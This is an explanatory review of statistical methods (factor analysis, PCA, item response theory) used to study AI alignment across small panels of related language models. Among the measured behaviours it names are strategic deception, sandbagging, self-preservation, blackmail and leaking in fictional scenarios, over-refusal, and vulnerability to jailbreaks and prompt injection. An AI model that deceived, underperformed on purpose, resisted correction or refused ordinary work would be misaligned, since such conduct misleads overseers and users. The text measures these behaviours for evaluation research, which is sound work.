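# Factor analysis and correlation studies of alignment in small populations of related AI models

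## What these studies measure and how they infer hidden properties

Factor analysis is a statistical method that infers a small number of hidden properties from the way many test scores rise and fall together. Psychologists developed it to study human intelligence. AI researchers have applied it to language models, first to their abilities and more recently to their alignment, which roughly means whether a model behaves as its makers and users want. They typically test a few dozen models on safety and ability, calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate, and try to infer how many separate properties could have produced those correlations.

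Suppose the models that most reliably refuse harmful requests also turn out to be the most honest. A single property may underlie both behaviours. The cause may instead be general ability, if stronger models do better on every test, including tests of good behaviour. Or a few companies may work hard on both refusals and honesty while the rest neglect both, in which case nothing inside the models need connect the two. If there is a single property, a short test could replace a long series of tests, and training a model to be honest might also improve its refusals. Training only for honesty would not improve refusals if the companies' priorities fully explain the correlation.

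In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, privacy protection and strategic deception. Another model graded each conversation from 1 to 5. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and a single component accounted for 60.2% of the variance. Across 19 of the models, scores on this component correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines several capability tests into one number for general ability. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment behaves as a unified construct, but they acknowledge that they had fewer models than behaviours and that developers who apply similar training across all these behaviours could have produced the same correlations.

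### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. It uses "propensity" rather than "alignment" because the word is less loaded. An alignment property, then, is a propensity that someone considers good or bad, such as honesty or refusing to help with a crime.

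*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel of models from 2024 and 2025 on GPQA and AgentHarm. GPQA, whose Diamond version has 198 graduate-level science questions, measures capability as the percentage of correct answers. AgentHarm measures an alignment property by giving a model tools and asking it to carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. A model that completes less of the tasks counts as safer.

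More capability is always at least as good as less, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. A model that refuses everything, for example, is useless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, and the third is worth only $5. A reckless model picks the third, a timid one takes the certain $10, and only a model with a moderate attitude to risk chooses the 50% chance of $30. An ordinary correlation measures straight-line relations, so it can miss the effect of a tendency that works best at a moderate level.

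A test of behaviour may not isolate the tendency either. Wang and colleagues score AgentHarm safety as one minus the share of the harmful task that the model completed, regardless of whether it refused. A model that attempts the task and fails therefore looks safe. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score on their panel, 0.89, but it is also one of the weakest models on GPQA, so its score could reflect refusals or failed attempts.

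### From a table of scores to a factor

Every study of this kind starts from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per test. Here are six of the 18 complete rows Wang and colleagues report. R-Judge specificity is the share of harmless agent transcripts that the model judges harmless. InjecAgent robustness measures how often the model resists instructions an attacker planted in the material it reads.

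| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 46.7 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 44.0 |

The correlation coefficient, r, says how closely two columns move together. For each model, take the distance of its score from the column average on both tests and multiply the two distances. Add up these products over all the models, then divide by the largest total that columns with this much spread could possibly give:

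r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Across all 18 models, GPQA and AgentHarm safety correlate very weakly, at about 0.16. Wang and colleagues instead use the rank version of the coefficient, which replaces each score with its position in the ranking so that one extreme model cannot dominate the result.

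Squaring r gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variance in one column of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other column captures. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and "explained" implies nothing about causes. For r = 0.16, the share is between 2 and 3%. Petrova and Burden found an r of 0.72 between their alignment component and capability, which gives 52%, so they remark that nearly half of the variation in alignment remains unexplained.

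A factor is an unobserved variable that would account for the correlations among a set of tests. The strength of the relation between one test and one factor is the test's loading, and with a single factor this is simply the correlation between the two. Take three imaginary tests, of refusal, honesty and resistance to manipulation, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor. Other things also affect each score, such as luck, the wording of the questions and quirks of the grader. The method assumes that these leftovers have nothing to do with one another from test to test. The factor is then the only reason for any two tests to agree, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

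- refusal and honesty: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- refusal and resistance to manipulation: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- honesty and resistance to manipulation: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Each test's squared loading is the share of its variance that comes from the factor. These shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, which average 65%.

In a real study, researchers see only the correlations and have to work backwards to the loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve refusal and dividing by the third cancels the other loadings and leaves the square of refusal's own: 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The square root, 0.9, is exactly the refusal test's loading on the hidden variable, even though that variable was never measured.

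With only three tests, a one-factor model will nearly always fit perfectly, whether or not a single factor really underlies the scores, because the analyst can choose three loadings to match three correlations. With four tests, four loadings have to match six correlations, so the model can fail to fit. Suppose two refusal tests correlate at 0.7 with each other, two honesty tests do the same, and the correlations between refusal and honesty are all around 0.1. No set of loadings on one factor can reproduce that pattern, so the analyst needs two factors.

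A factor is called general if nearly all the tests load on it in the same direction. Researchers have disputed for a century whether such a factor is a real property of the test-takers or just a convenient summary. In Petrova and Burden's data, 36 of the 37 behaviours loaded positively on the first component, from 0.232 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) to 0.963 for strategic deception. The exception was self-preservation, at −0.113. They suggest it may be opposed to general alignment, but the component explains about 1% of the variance in self-preservation across the 24 models, so it is safer to treat the two as unrelated.

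Strictly speaking, that component came from principal component analysis (PCA), not factor analysis. PCA finds the weighted sum of test scores with the most variance. Analysts usually rescale every test to a variance of 1, so 37 behaviours have a total variance of 37. The first component's variance, called its eigenvalue, was 22.28, which is the 60.2% of the total reported above. Many papers treat the two methods as interchangeable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), for example, defines the general factor of language models as their first principal component.

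Unlike factor analysis, PCA doesn't try to separate what the tests share from the noise in each one. On the three imaginary tests, it gives loadings of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83, while the true loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so it overstates the weakest test's loading the most. It also attributes 76% of the variance to the first component, while the factor accounts for 65%. The gap narrows as the number of tests grows, so it is probably modest with 37, but it doesn't disappear. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this is why capability estimates from PCA overfit the benchmarks used, and found that they predicted results on new benchmarks less well than estimates from a model that allows for measurement error.

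Item response theory (IRT), the family of models behind admissions exams such as the SAT, analyzes single questions instead of whole tests. It jointly estimates each test-taker's level of the hidden trait, each question's difficulty, and each question's discrimination, meaning how well it separates test-takers just above that difficulty from those just below. A right answer to a more discriminating question counts for more, and researchers can compare models that answered different questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted IRT to propensities by giving each question a band between too little of the tendency and too much. Even with ten thousand questions, a study of 20 models still provides evidence about only 20 models.

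### From schoolchildren to language models

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a table of correlations from a preparatory school among Classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. All 15 correlations were positive, from 0.40 to 0.83. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw in varying degrees on a "common fundamental Function", later known as g.

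Spearman's evidence went beyond the correlations all being positive. If one factor explains the correlations among four tests, then splitting the tests into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations must give the same number for every pairing, because the result is always the product of all four loadings. For his four school subjects, the three possible pairings give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not equal.

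Spearman's main correlation came from only 22 pupils. He defended the small number by pointing out that the correlation was over twenty times its probable error, far too large to be an accident. But that argument depends on treating the pupils as independent draws from a population. Schoolmates are not quite independent, because they share teachers and a social class. Related AI models are even less so, because one may be a retrained copy of another.

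This is common with language models because of how developers make them. Pre-training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues a text but does not follow instructions, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Post-training is all the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. It consists mainly of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

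A base model can have many descendants, each of which may also descend from other models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a small agent model whose developers started from a distilled base, then applied fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and further distillation from a teacher model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), distillation can spread capabilities even from closed models. Models from different companies can therefore share inherited traits, and outsiders may not know to look for them.

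Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, were among the first to study language models the way Spearman studied pupils. They argued that there were finally enough models, with enough variety, to study the differences between them as psychologists study differences between people. They tested 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. But 21 of the 29 models came from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21, and some were successive versions of the same product a few months apart. Later samples are broader but still not large. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models from thirteen families, an average of between two and three per family.

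The effect of shared descent is easy to see in the scores Wang and colleagues collected. Their 18 models include three Llamas, which have the three lowest R-Judge specificities. On InjecAgent, all three score between 0.31 and 0.35, while most of the panel scores above 0.7. On AgentHarm, though, they range from 0.39 to 0.89. Shared origins seem to make models behave alike in some ways but not others, so scores from these 18 models can carry less information than scores from 18 unrelated models would.

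Models also differ in scale, meaning parameter count and training compute, in a way that people don't. Scale predicts scores so well that, as Kearns found, a supposed general ability can be little more than a proxy for parameter count. Release date has a similar effect. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on the last one and tune it against known benchmarks, so early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. A sample that spans several years will show strong positive correlations between scores for that reason alone.

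The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets their specifications. Researchers outside the company can test only the resulting model, not the versions that failed. This reduces the variation needed to detect a correlation. In Petrova and Burden's data, for example, harmful-content behaviour averaged 4.65 out of 5 with little spread. Selection can also create a correlation among released models that doesn't exist among all the models a company trained. If the company releases a model only when its combined safety and ability reach some threshold, a less able model must be safer to be released, so the two properties will look negatively correlated even if they are unrelated.

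Spearman saw a version of this problem when data from Columbia University failed to show his neat pattern. He replied that a university was the wrong place to look, because students pick the subjects that serve their purposes and divide their effort accordingly. By that age, he wrote, "strong ties of a wholly artificial sort have intervened". He wanted pupils who could be compared on roughly equal terms in every subject. Released language models are much more like the Columbia students, because each was trained toward whatever its developer cared about.

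## Choosing the models, the tests and the scoring

Before computing any correlations, researchers choose the models (the rows of the score matrix), the tests (its columns), and who or what grades the answers. Any of these choices can create a correlation between unrelated properties or hide a real one.

### What counts as one model

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, lists Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning, and IBM's Granite 4.0 models with and without an added safety filter. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, a statistical audit of the leaderboard, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) gave each version its own row. This is a problem for a correlation because near-copies put almost the same point on the graph twice, though it makes sense for comparing products, since a filter changes what users get. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response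 Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) chose their 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more.

Agents are harder to count, because an agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and handles its errors. According to a textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab, a model's estimated "ability" partly reflects the scaffold. If researchers run some models in a good scaffold and others in a poor one, scores on all the agent tests will be correlated, whatever the models are like.

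A model may change even when its name stays the same. Researchers reach most commercial models through an API, a connection for sending requests to the company's computers, and the company can change or withdraw the model behind it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score school essays, and repeated the scoring of the same 12 essays at intervals to detect such changes. One provider withdrew a model during the study. Wang and colleagues use a recorded version at a particular API address as their unit of analysis, which at least makes clear what they tested.

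Ideally the models would be a random sample, but nobody has a list of all AI models to draw from. Researchers mostly choose models that are well known and easy to access, and the result can depend on which ones they choose. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among 19 models they added later, the correlation was 0.07. Given the large uncertainty, the difference could be due to chance, but neither correlation can safely be generalized to all AI models.

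Restricting the sample to the best models can leave little variation between them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which examines benchmarks scored by AI judges, reports that differences between ten current frontier models account for only 1.9 to 4.2% of the variance on three of four sets of questions. Correlations in such a sample could be mostly noise.

### Selection before release

Suppose a company trains 16 models, one for every combination of a capability score from 1 to 4 and a safety score from 1 to 4. Capability and safety are then completely unrelated, with a correlation of exactly zero. The company releases a model only if its two scores add up to at least 6, which leaves six models:

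| Released model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both averages are 3.33. Each model's two differences from the averages, multiplied together and summed over the models, give −1.67. The squared differences add up to 3.33 for each property, so r = −1.67 / 3.33 = −0.5. Someone who sees only these six models might conclude that making a model safer makes it less capable.

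If the scores follow a bell curve instead of a grid, releasing the top half of models by total score gives a correlation of −0.47, and releasing the top tenth gives −0.71. The same selection can also hide a real relation. If the true correlation between the two properties were 0.47, the correlation among the top half would be zero. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines it as a false association that comes from conditioning on a collider, which is a variable that two others both influence (here, the decision to release).

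The effect depends on the release rule. If the company instead requires a score of at least 3 on each property separately, it releases four models, and the correlation stays at zero. Outsiders rarely know the rule or see the scores of unreleased models, so they usually can't correct for it. But they can say whether a given rule would raise or lower the correlation. For example, Petrova and Burden found a positive correlation between alignment and capability, and a rule based on the total would have made that correlation too small.

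Researchers can introduce the same problem when they drop models that can't complete a test. For example, Wang and colleagues could run AgentHarm only on models with built-in tool use, so a model needed some capability to be included in the comparison.

### Ceilings and missing scores

A test that gives every model the same score can't correlate with anything. Petrova and Burden dropped 27 scenarios because all their models received identical scores. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 questions, 8% of their total, because every generative model gave the same answer. Many of these were safety questions.

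A partial ceiling weakens a correlation without removing it. For example, suppose two tests have bell-shaped scores and would correlate at 0.8 if neither had a ceiling. If one is so easy that half the models get full marks, the correlation falls to about 0.68, and if nine in ten do, to about 0.42.

Two easy tests can also produce a very high correlation from almost no evidence, because the result depends on one or two weak models. If 19 of 20 models get full marks on both tests and the remaining model fails both, the correlation is 1. If one model fails only the first test and another fails only the second, the correlation is −0.05.

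The obvious remedy for ceiling effects is to use harder questions. Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training, and 11 of them refused every request. When they averaged the results of three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score. The correlation between jailbreak scores and AgentHarm safety, after adjusting for capability, rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

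Missing scores distort results more when they are not missing at random. On InjecAgent, the share of outputs in a valid format ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models, and more capable models tended to produce more valid outputs. Llama-3.1-8B produced only 116 valid outputs out of 300. It resisted the attack in 32% of those, but its score would be 12% if every invalid output counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. The rule for scoring invalid outputs can therefore move a model from the bottom of a ranking to the middle.

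Analysts often estimate missing scores, which is called imputation. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.50 and a quarter of the scores on one are missing at random. Filling in that test's average lowers the correlation to 0.43. Filling in predictions from the other test raises it to 0.55, because the estimated scores lie exactly on the prediction line. An analyst who predicts missing safety scores from other safety scores therefore adds some of the agreement that later appears in the factor analysis.

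It is safer to try the whole range of possible values for a missing score. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, so Wang and colleagues tried every combination of scores for them in steps of 0.01. The correlation with jailbreak safety stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, although with some of the values the uncertainty interval included zero.

### Which direction is good

If model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones, and model B refuses 90% and 5%, averaging the refusal rates gives A a score of 79.5 and B a score of 47.5. Reversing the score for harmless requests, so that a high score means good behaviour on both tests, gives A 69.5 and B 92.5.

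Reversing a test's scoring changes the sign of all its correlations but not their size, so it can change whether a factor looks general. If cautious models refuse more of everything, counting every refusal as safe will produce a general factor of "safety" that is really caution. If the over-refusal tests are reversed, the same data will show a trade-off. Researchers should fix the direction of each test before they see the correlations. They also need both tests that penalize too little caution and tests that penalize too much, because otherwise a model can do well by behaving indiscriminately. For example, always answering "unsafe" beats five real models on R-Judge's headline score.

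Wang and colleagues checked for this with XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of them, o3-mini refused 30%, and no other model refused more than 15%. Across 17 models, over-refusal had almost no relation to AgentHarm safety (−0.01 after adjusting for capability), so blanket refusal probably doesn't explain the AgentHarm scores.

### Wrong answer keys

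Land and Bikel searched for faulty questions among 20,986 from seven benchmarks. The benchmarks covered factual knowledge and choosing the best of several AI answers. In one benchmark question, a user asks how to beat their wife at checkers, and both candidate answers refuse to help with violence, so neither deserves to be marked correct.

They used item response theory to look for wrong answer keys. Better models should match a correct key more often, so if models increasingly prefer a different answer as their ability rises, the key is probably wrong. For each question, they fitted one curve on which the strongest possible model always matches the key and another on which it never does. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

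This flagged 874 questions. GPT-5.4 reviewed the arguments for the competing answers and classed 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled. The errors came from mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets into later benchmarks, and questions without a single best answer. Copied mistakes are a particular problem in correlation studies, because two benchmarks with the same wrong answers will correlate for that reason alone.

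The method is less accurate with fewer models. Of the 100 questions it ranked as most suspicious, 98% were actually mislabelled when it used the full panel, 90% when it used 29 models and 71% when it used seven. A study of two dozen models could still use it to decide which questions to review by hand.

Deleting the flagged questions automatically would be a mistake, especially in a safety test. More capable models may really behave worse in some situations, and the method would flag the questions that show this. Removing every question on which generally well-behaved models do badly would also make scores on the remaining questions more strongly correlated, which could artificially create the general factor that the study was supposed to test for.

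### One judge for every behaviour

Many alignment tests have no answer key, so another AI model grades the responses. If this judge is biased towards confident, well-organised writing, a model that writes this way will get slightly better grades for honesty, privacy and everything else. This creates shared-method variance, a correlation between tests that comes from a common judge, format or scoring rule.

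If the judge's taste accounts for a quarter of the variance in every grade, and the behaviours are otherwise unrelated, every pair of behaviours will correlate at 0.25. With 37 behaviours, the first principal component then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 36 × 0.25 = 10, or 27% of the total variance, and every behaviour loads on it positively. Some of Petrova and Burden's 60.2% could come from the judge's taste, since Claude Opus 4.5 graded all 37 behaviours. However, judges from two other companies gave broadly similar grades on a subset.

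A judge that is equally harsh to every model doesn't affect the correlations, because it subtracts the same number from every grade. Judges can differ greatly in harshness. In Sunkavalli's study, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, even though all twelve agreed with human graders to a similar degree. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that switching judges changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points but rarely changed accuracy.

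The judge's harshness does matter if it changes partway through a study. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the grades, by up to 133 points. If an upgrade raises every grade for half the models by one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), two otherwise unrelated tests will correlate at 0.2. Researchers should keep the same version of the judge throughout, or regrade everything with the new one.

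Grading each behaviour in a separate request also helps. Sunkavalli found that this halved the halo effect, the tendency for one overall impression to influence every grade. The grades were for essays, so the improvement may differ for safety tests. Another check is to correlate one judge's honesty grades with a different judge's privacy grades. The judges should come from different model families, since *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that judges disagree 2.17 times as much across families as within them.

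Questionnaires have a similar problem, even though no judge scores them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites evidence that models shift their answers toward what sounds socially desirable by up to 1.2 standard deviations, and that more capable models do this more. A questionnaire could therefore make alignment appear to rise with capability even if behaviour stayed the same.

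### Repeating the tests

Running the same models through the same test twice shows how much of a score is luck. The correlation between the two runs estimates the test's reliability, the share of its variance that is stable. When a study compares two tests, the expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. Two properties with a true correlation of 0.8 will show a correlation of only 0.56 if both tests have a reliability of 0.7.

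Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test. They then split the questions into halves and checked whether both halves ranked the models alike. The consistency was at least 0.96 for the tests with many questions, but only 0.70 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios. This check can show whether the rankings depend on the choice of questions, but not whether a model would behave differently if it were tested again.

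Repeating only the grading measures the judge's consistency. Sunkavalli found that judges needed at most two gradings of an essay to give stable scores, but averaging more gradings didn't bring the scores closer to human grades. High reliability doesn't rule out shared-method variance either, since a judge can have the same bias every time.

### Whether a question means the same for every family

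Suppose a test scores a model as secretive if it won't reveal its developer's instructions. If one company trains its models to keep those instructions confidential and another lets its models share them, a refusal is obedience in the first company's models but may be secrecy in the second's.

Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same thing in every group. In the usual equation, a score is a baseline, plus the loading times the hidden trait, plus noise. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human psychological tests, distinguishes strong invariance, where all these parameters are equal across groups, from metric invariance, where only the loadings are equal. If two model families have different baselines, comparing their average scores is misleading, and pooling them distorts correlations. Upgrading the judge halfway through scoring would distort correlations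 in the same way.

The standard check is to fit the same factor model to each group and test whether its parameters can be set equal across groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the factor model must first fit acceptably within each group, and reports that no model of human personality fitted the AI data well enough to proceed to the equality test. With two or three AI models per family, researchers can't attempt this check.

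Researchers can instead look for problems in single questions. A question has differential item functioning (DIF) if it behaves differently for groups with the same ability (*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, 2025). In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for DIF in five capability benchmarks, using results from thousands of models, and rescored the models on the half of the questions with the least DIF. Overall rankings hardly changed. But among pairs of models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other, 31 to 47% switched order on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11 to 25% for random sets of questions of the same length. DIF is therefore likely to matter most in a study of models with similar scores, such as the leading models of a single year.

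### The audit of HELM Safety

Stewart and colleagues asked whether HELM Safety, as it stood in June 2026, measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They kept the 81 of 87 leaderboard models that had complete data. Three of the four relevant datasets were too easy to be useful, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94, which left only HarmBench, with an average of 0.67. Two AI judges had graded each answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

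Of the 398 usable HarmBench questions, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place the request in a longer context and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted IRT models to the rest and used them to predict the hidden results. They scored the predictions with log-loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, so lower scores are better. The best single-trait IRT model scored 0.322, and an IRT model with a separate trait for each kind of question scored 0.258.

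The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright questions, two traits still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293).

They then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar overall refusal scores. Thirteen questions showed DIF. When they matched the models separately on each kind of question, only one question did. The companies' models may therefore differ mainly in which kinds of request they refuse, not in how they interpret particular questions. But the matching scores came from the same questions, so matching on them could also have hidden real differences between the companies. Closed models passed 78% of the questions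 and open models 51%, but a comparison of the two groups found no DIF, so a large difference in safety doesn't by itself show that the questions are unfair.

Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that models from one developer are not independent test-takers. This affects both the test for separate traits and the test for DIF. They hid individual answers rather than whole models, so when they predicted a hidden answer from one Claude model, the fitting data could still include answers from closely related models. Extra traits may have improved the predictions partly by capturing similarities among each developer's models. The audit is good evidence that one score can't summarise how these 81 models behave on HarmBench, but much weaker evidence about how many separate tendencies a model has.

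## Extracting factors and deciding how many there are

To estimate how many properties underlie a score matrix, researchers calculate the correlations between tests, extract factors from them, decide how many factors to keep, and rotate those factors into a form they can interpret. The same scores can yield one factor or several, depending on the analyst's choices at each step.

### From correlations to factors

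A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of tests. The ordinary correlation coefficient works well for tests with a wide range of scores, but for pass-or-fail questions it also depends on how difficult each question is. If 10% of models pass one question and 90% pass another, the correlation between the two can't exceed 0.11, even if every model that passes the hard question also passes the easy one. Questions of similar difficulty can therefore form a factor of their own even when all the questions measure the same trait.

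Tetrachoric correlation is meant to avoid this by estimating the correlation between the continuous traits behind two pass-or-fail results. But in *Refactor Analysis*, Hardy (2026) found that both tetrachoric and ordinary correlations tend to make pass-or-fail data look closer to one-dimensional than they are.

In the earlier example, two refusal tests and two honesty tests correlate at 0.7 within each pair and at 0.1 between pairs. Their correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1.9, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Each eigenvalue after the first is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the scores can have while being uncorrelated with all the earlier sums.

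All four tests load on the first component at 0.69. Someone who stopped there would report a general factor explaining 47.5% of the variance, even though refusal and honesty are almost uncorrelated in this example. The second eigenvalue, 1.5, shows that the tests form two groups.

Extraction is the step that turns the matrix into loadings. PCA works on the matrix as it stands, with a 1 on the diagonal for each test's correlation with itself. Factor analysis replaces each 1 with the share of the test's variance that it has in common with the other tests, as the lecture notes *Factor Analysis* illustrate. In the example that share is 0.7. A popular version, minimum-residual extraction, chooses the loadings that bring the reproduced correlations as close as possible to the observed ones. Here two factors reproduce all six correlations exactly:

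| Test | Factor 1, unrotated | Factor 2, unrotated | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Refusal B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Honesty A | 0.63 | −0.55 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Honesty B | 0.63 | −0.55 | 0.06 | 0.83 |

Before rotation, there seems to be a general factor and a second factor on which refusal and honesty tests load with opposite signs. After rotation, there is a refusal factor and an honesty factor. The two versions reproduce the correlations equally well, so analysts can't use the data to choose between them. They usually prefer the rotated version because each test then loads mainly on one factor, which makes the factors easier to name.

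Some rotations keep the factors uncorrelated, while others, such as oblimin, let them correlate. Allowing correlation is often more realistic, since nobody expects refusal and honesty to be perfectly unrelated. In the example, oblimin would give each test a loading of 0.84 on its own factor and zero on the other, with a correlation of 0.14 between the two factors. These correlations also matter for the argument about a general factor, because a broader factor can lie behind several narrow ones only if the narrow ones correlate strongly.

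### How many factors to keep

Random numbers also produce large eigenvalues, because some tests will correlate by chance when there are few models. For purely random scores on p tests from n models, the largest eigenvalue is roughly (1 + √(p/n))², or about 1.5 for eight tests and 134 models and about 5.0 for 37 tests and 24 models. The old rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 would therefore find many factors in a small table of noise.

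Another common method is to plot the eigenvalues in order and look for the bend where they level off. The number of factors can depend heavily on the method. In *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024), an analysis of measurements of computer code, the suggested number was 21 by parallel analysis, five by the eigenvalue-above-1 rule, two to seven by the bend, and six by theory. The analysts tentatively kept seven.

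Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the real eigenvalues with those of random data of the same shape. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes a popular version. The analyst shuffles each column of the score matrix separately, which keeps each test's scores but assigns them to random models. After many shuffles, the analyst compares the largest real eigenvalue with the largest from each shuffle, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The analyst keeps a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds, for example, 95% of the corresponding shuffled ones, and stops at the first factor that fails.

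Parallel analysis has done well in simulations, where it usually erred by keeping too many factors. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, parallel analysis of 240 questionnaire items kept 19 factors. The researchers treated many of these as small artefacts of the method and chose five after comparing the fit, replicability and interpretability of five- to nine-factor solutions.

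A very strong first factor can cause the opposite mistake, which Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Shuffling scatters the variance from the first factor but doesn't remove it, so the comparison treats it as noise and sets the threshold for the next factor too high. They mention students' overall ability in educational tests as a typical example of such a strong factor. Their remedy is to estimate the first factor, subtract it from the data, and look for further factors in what is left.

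Simulations in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) show the problem. Two versions of parallel analysis found both factors when both were strong, but only the strong one when the other was much weaker. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still lists sensitivity to large factors as a weakness of existing versions. Parallel analysis is therefore likely to miss a second factor in an AI study that finds one dominant factor.

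Researchers can also choose whether to count components or factors, and the two counts can differ. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) shows that a standard software package counts both at once, with separate thresholds. According to *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015), many researchers have found that the classical counting methods work better for components, and some advise using the component count even when the next step is factor analysis.

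### Fit indices and prediction

Fit indices measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the correlations. Two common ones are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here χ² measures the total gap between the observed and reproduced correlations, and N is the number of AI models. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of correlations minus the number of loadings the analyst was free to adjust. The χ² and df marked with a zero are the values for a baseline in which no two tests correlate. If χ² is smaller than df, the misfit counts as zero. By convention, an RMSEA below 0.06 indicates a close fit and a CFI above 0.95 an acceptable one.

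Adding factors uses up degrees of freedom quickly when there are few tests. Eight tests have 28 correlations. A one-factor model has eight loadings to estimate, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom, but a three-factor model leaves only seven. A good fit with three factors is therefore much weaker evidence for the model than a good fit with one.

A model can also reproduce the correlations well but the scores badly. Hardy tested this on 200 public datasets of pass-or-fail answers, using a one-factor model to reconstruct each original table. The usual measures of fit agreed with one another but were only weakly related to how well the reconstruction worked, especially for test-takers and questions held out together.

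Prediction error can't always show how many traits there are, though. Stewart and colleagues predicted hidden answers on HarmBench using models that didn't include information about which questions belonged together. Every version with two to ten traits beat the best one-trait model, but their errors were almost the same, between 0.282 and 0.287, so they give no reason to prefer three traits to eight.

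### One component behind 37 behaviours

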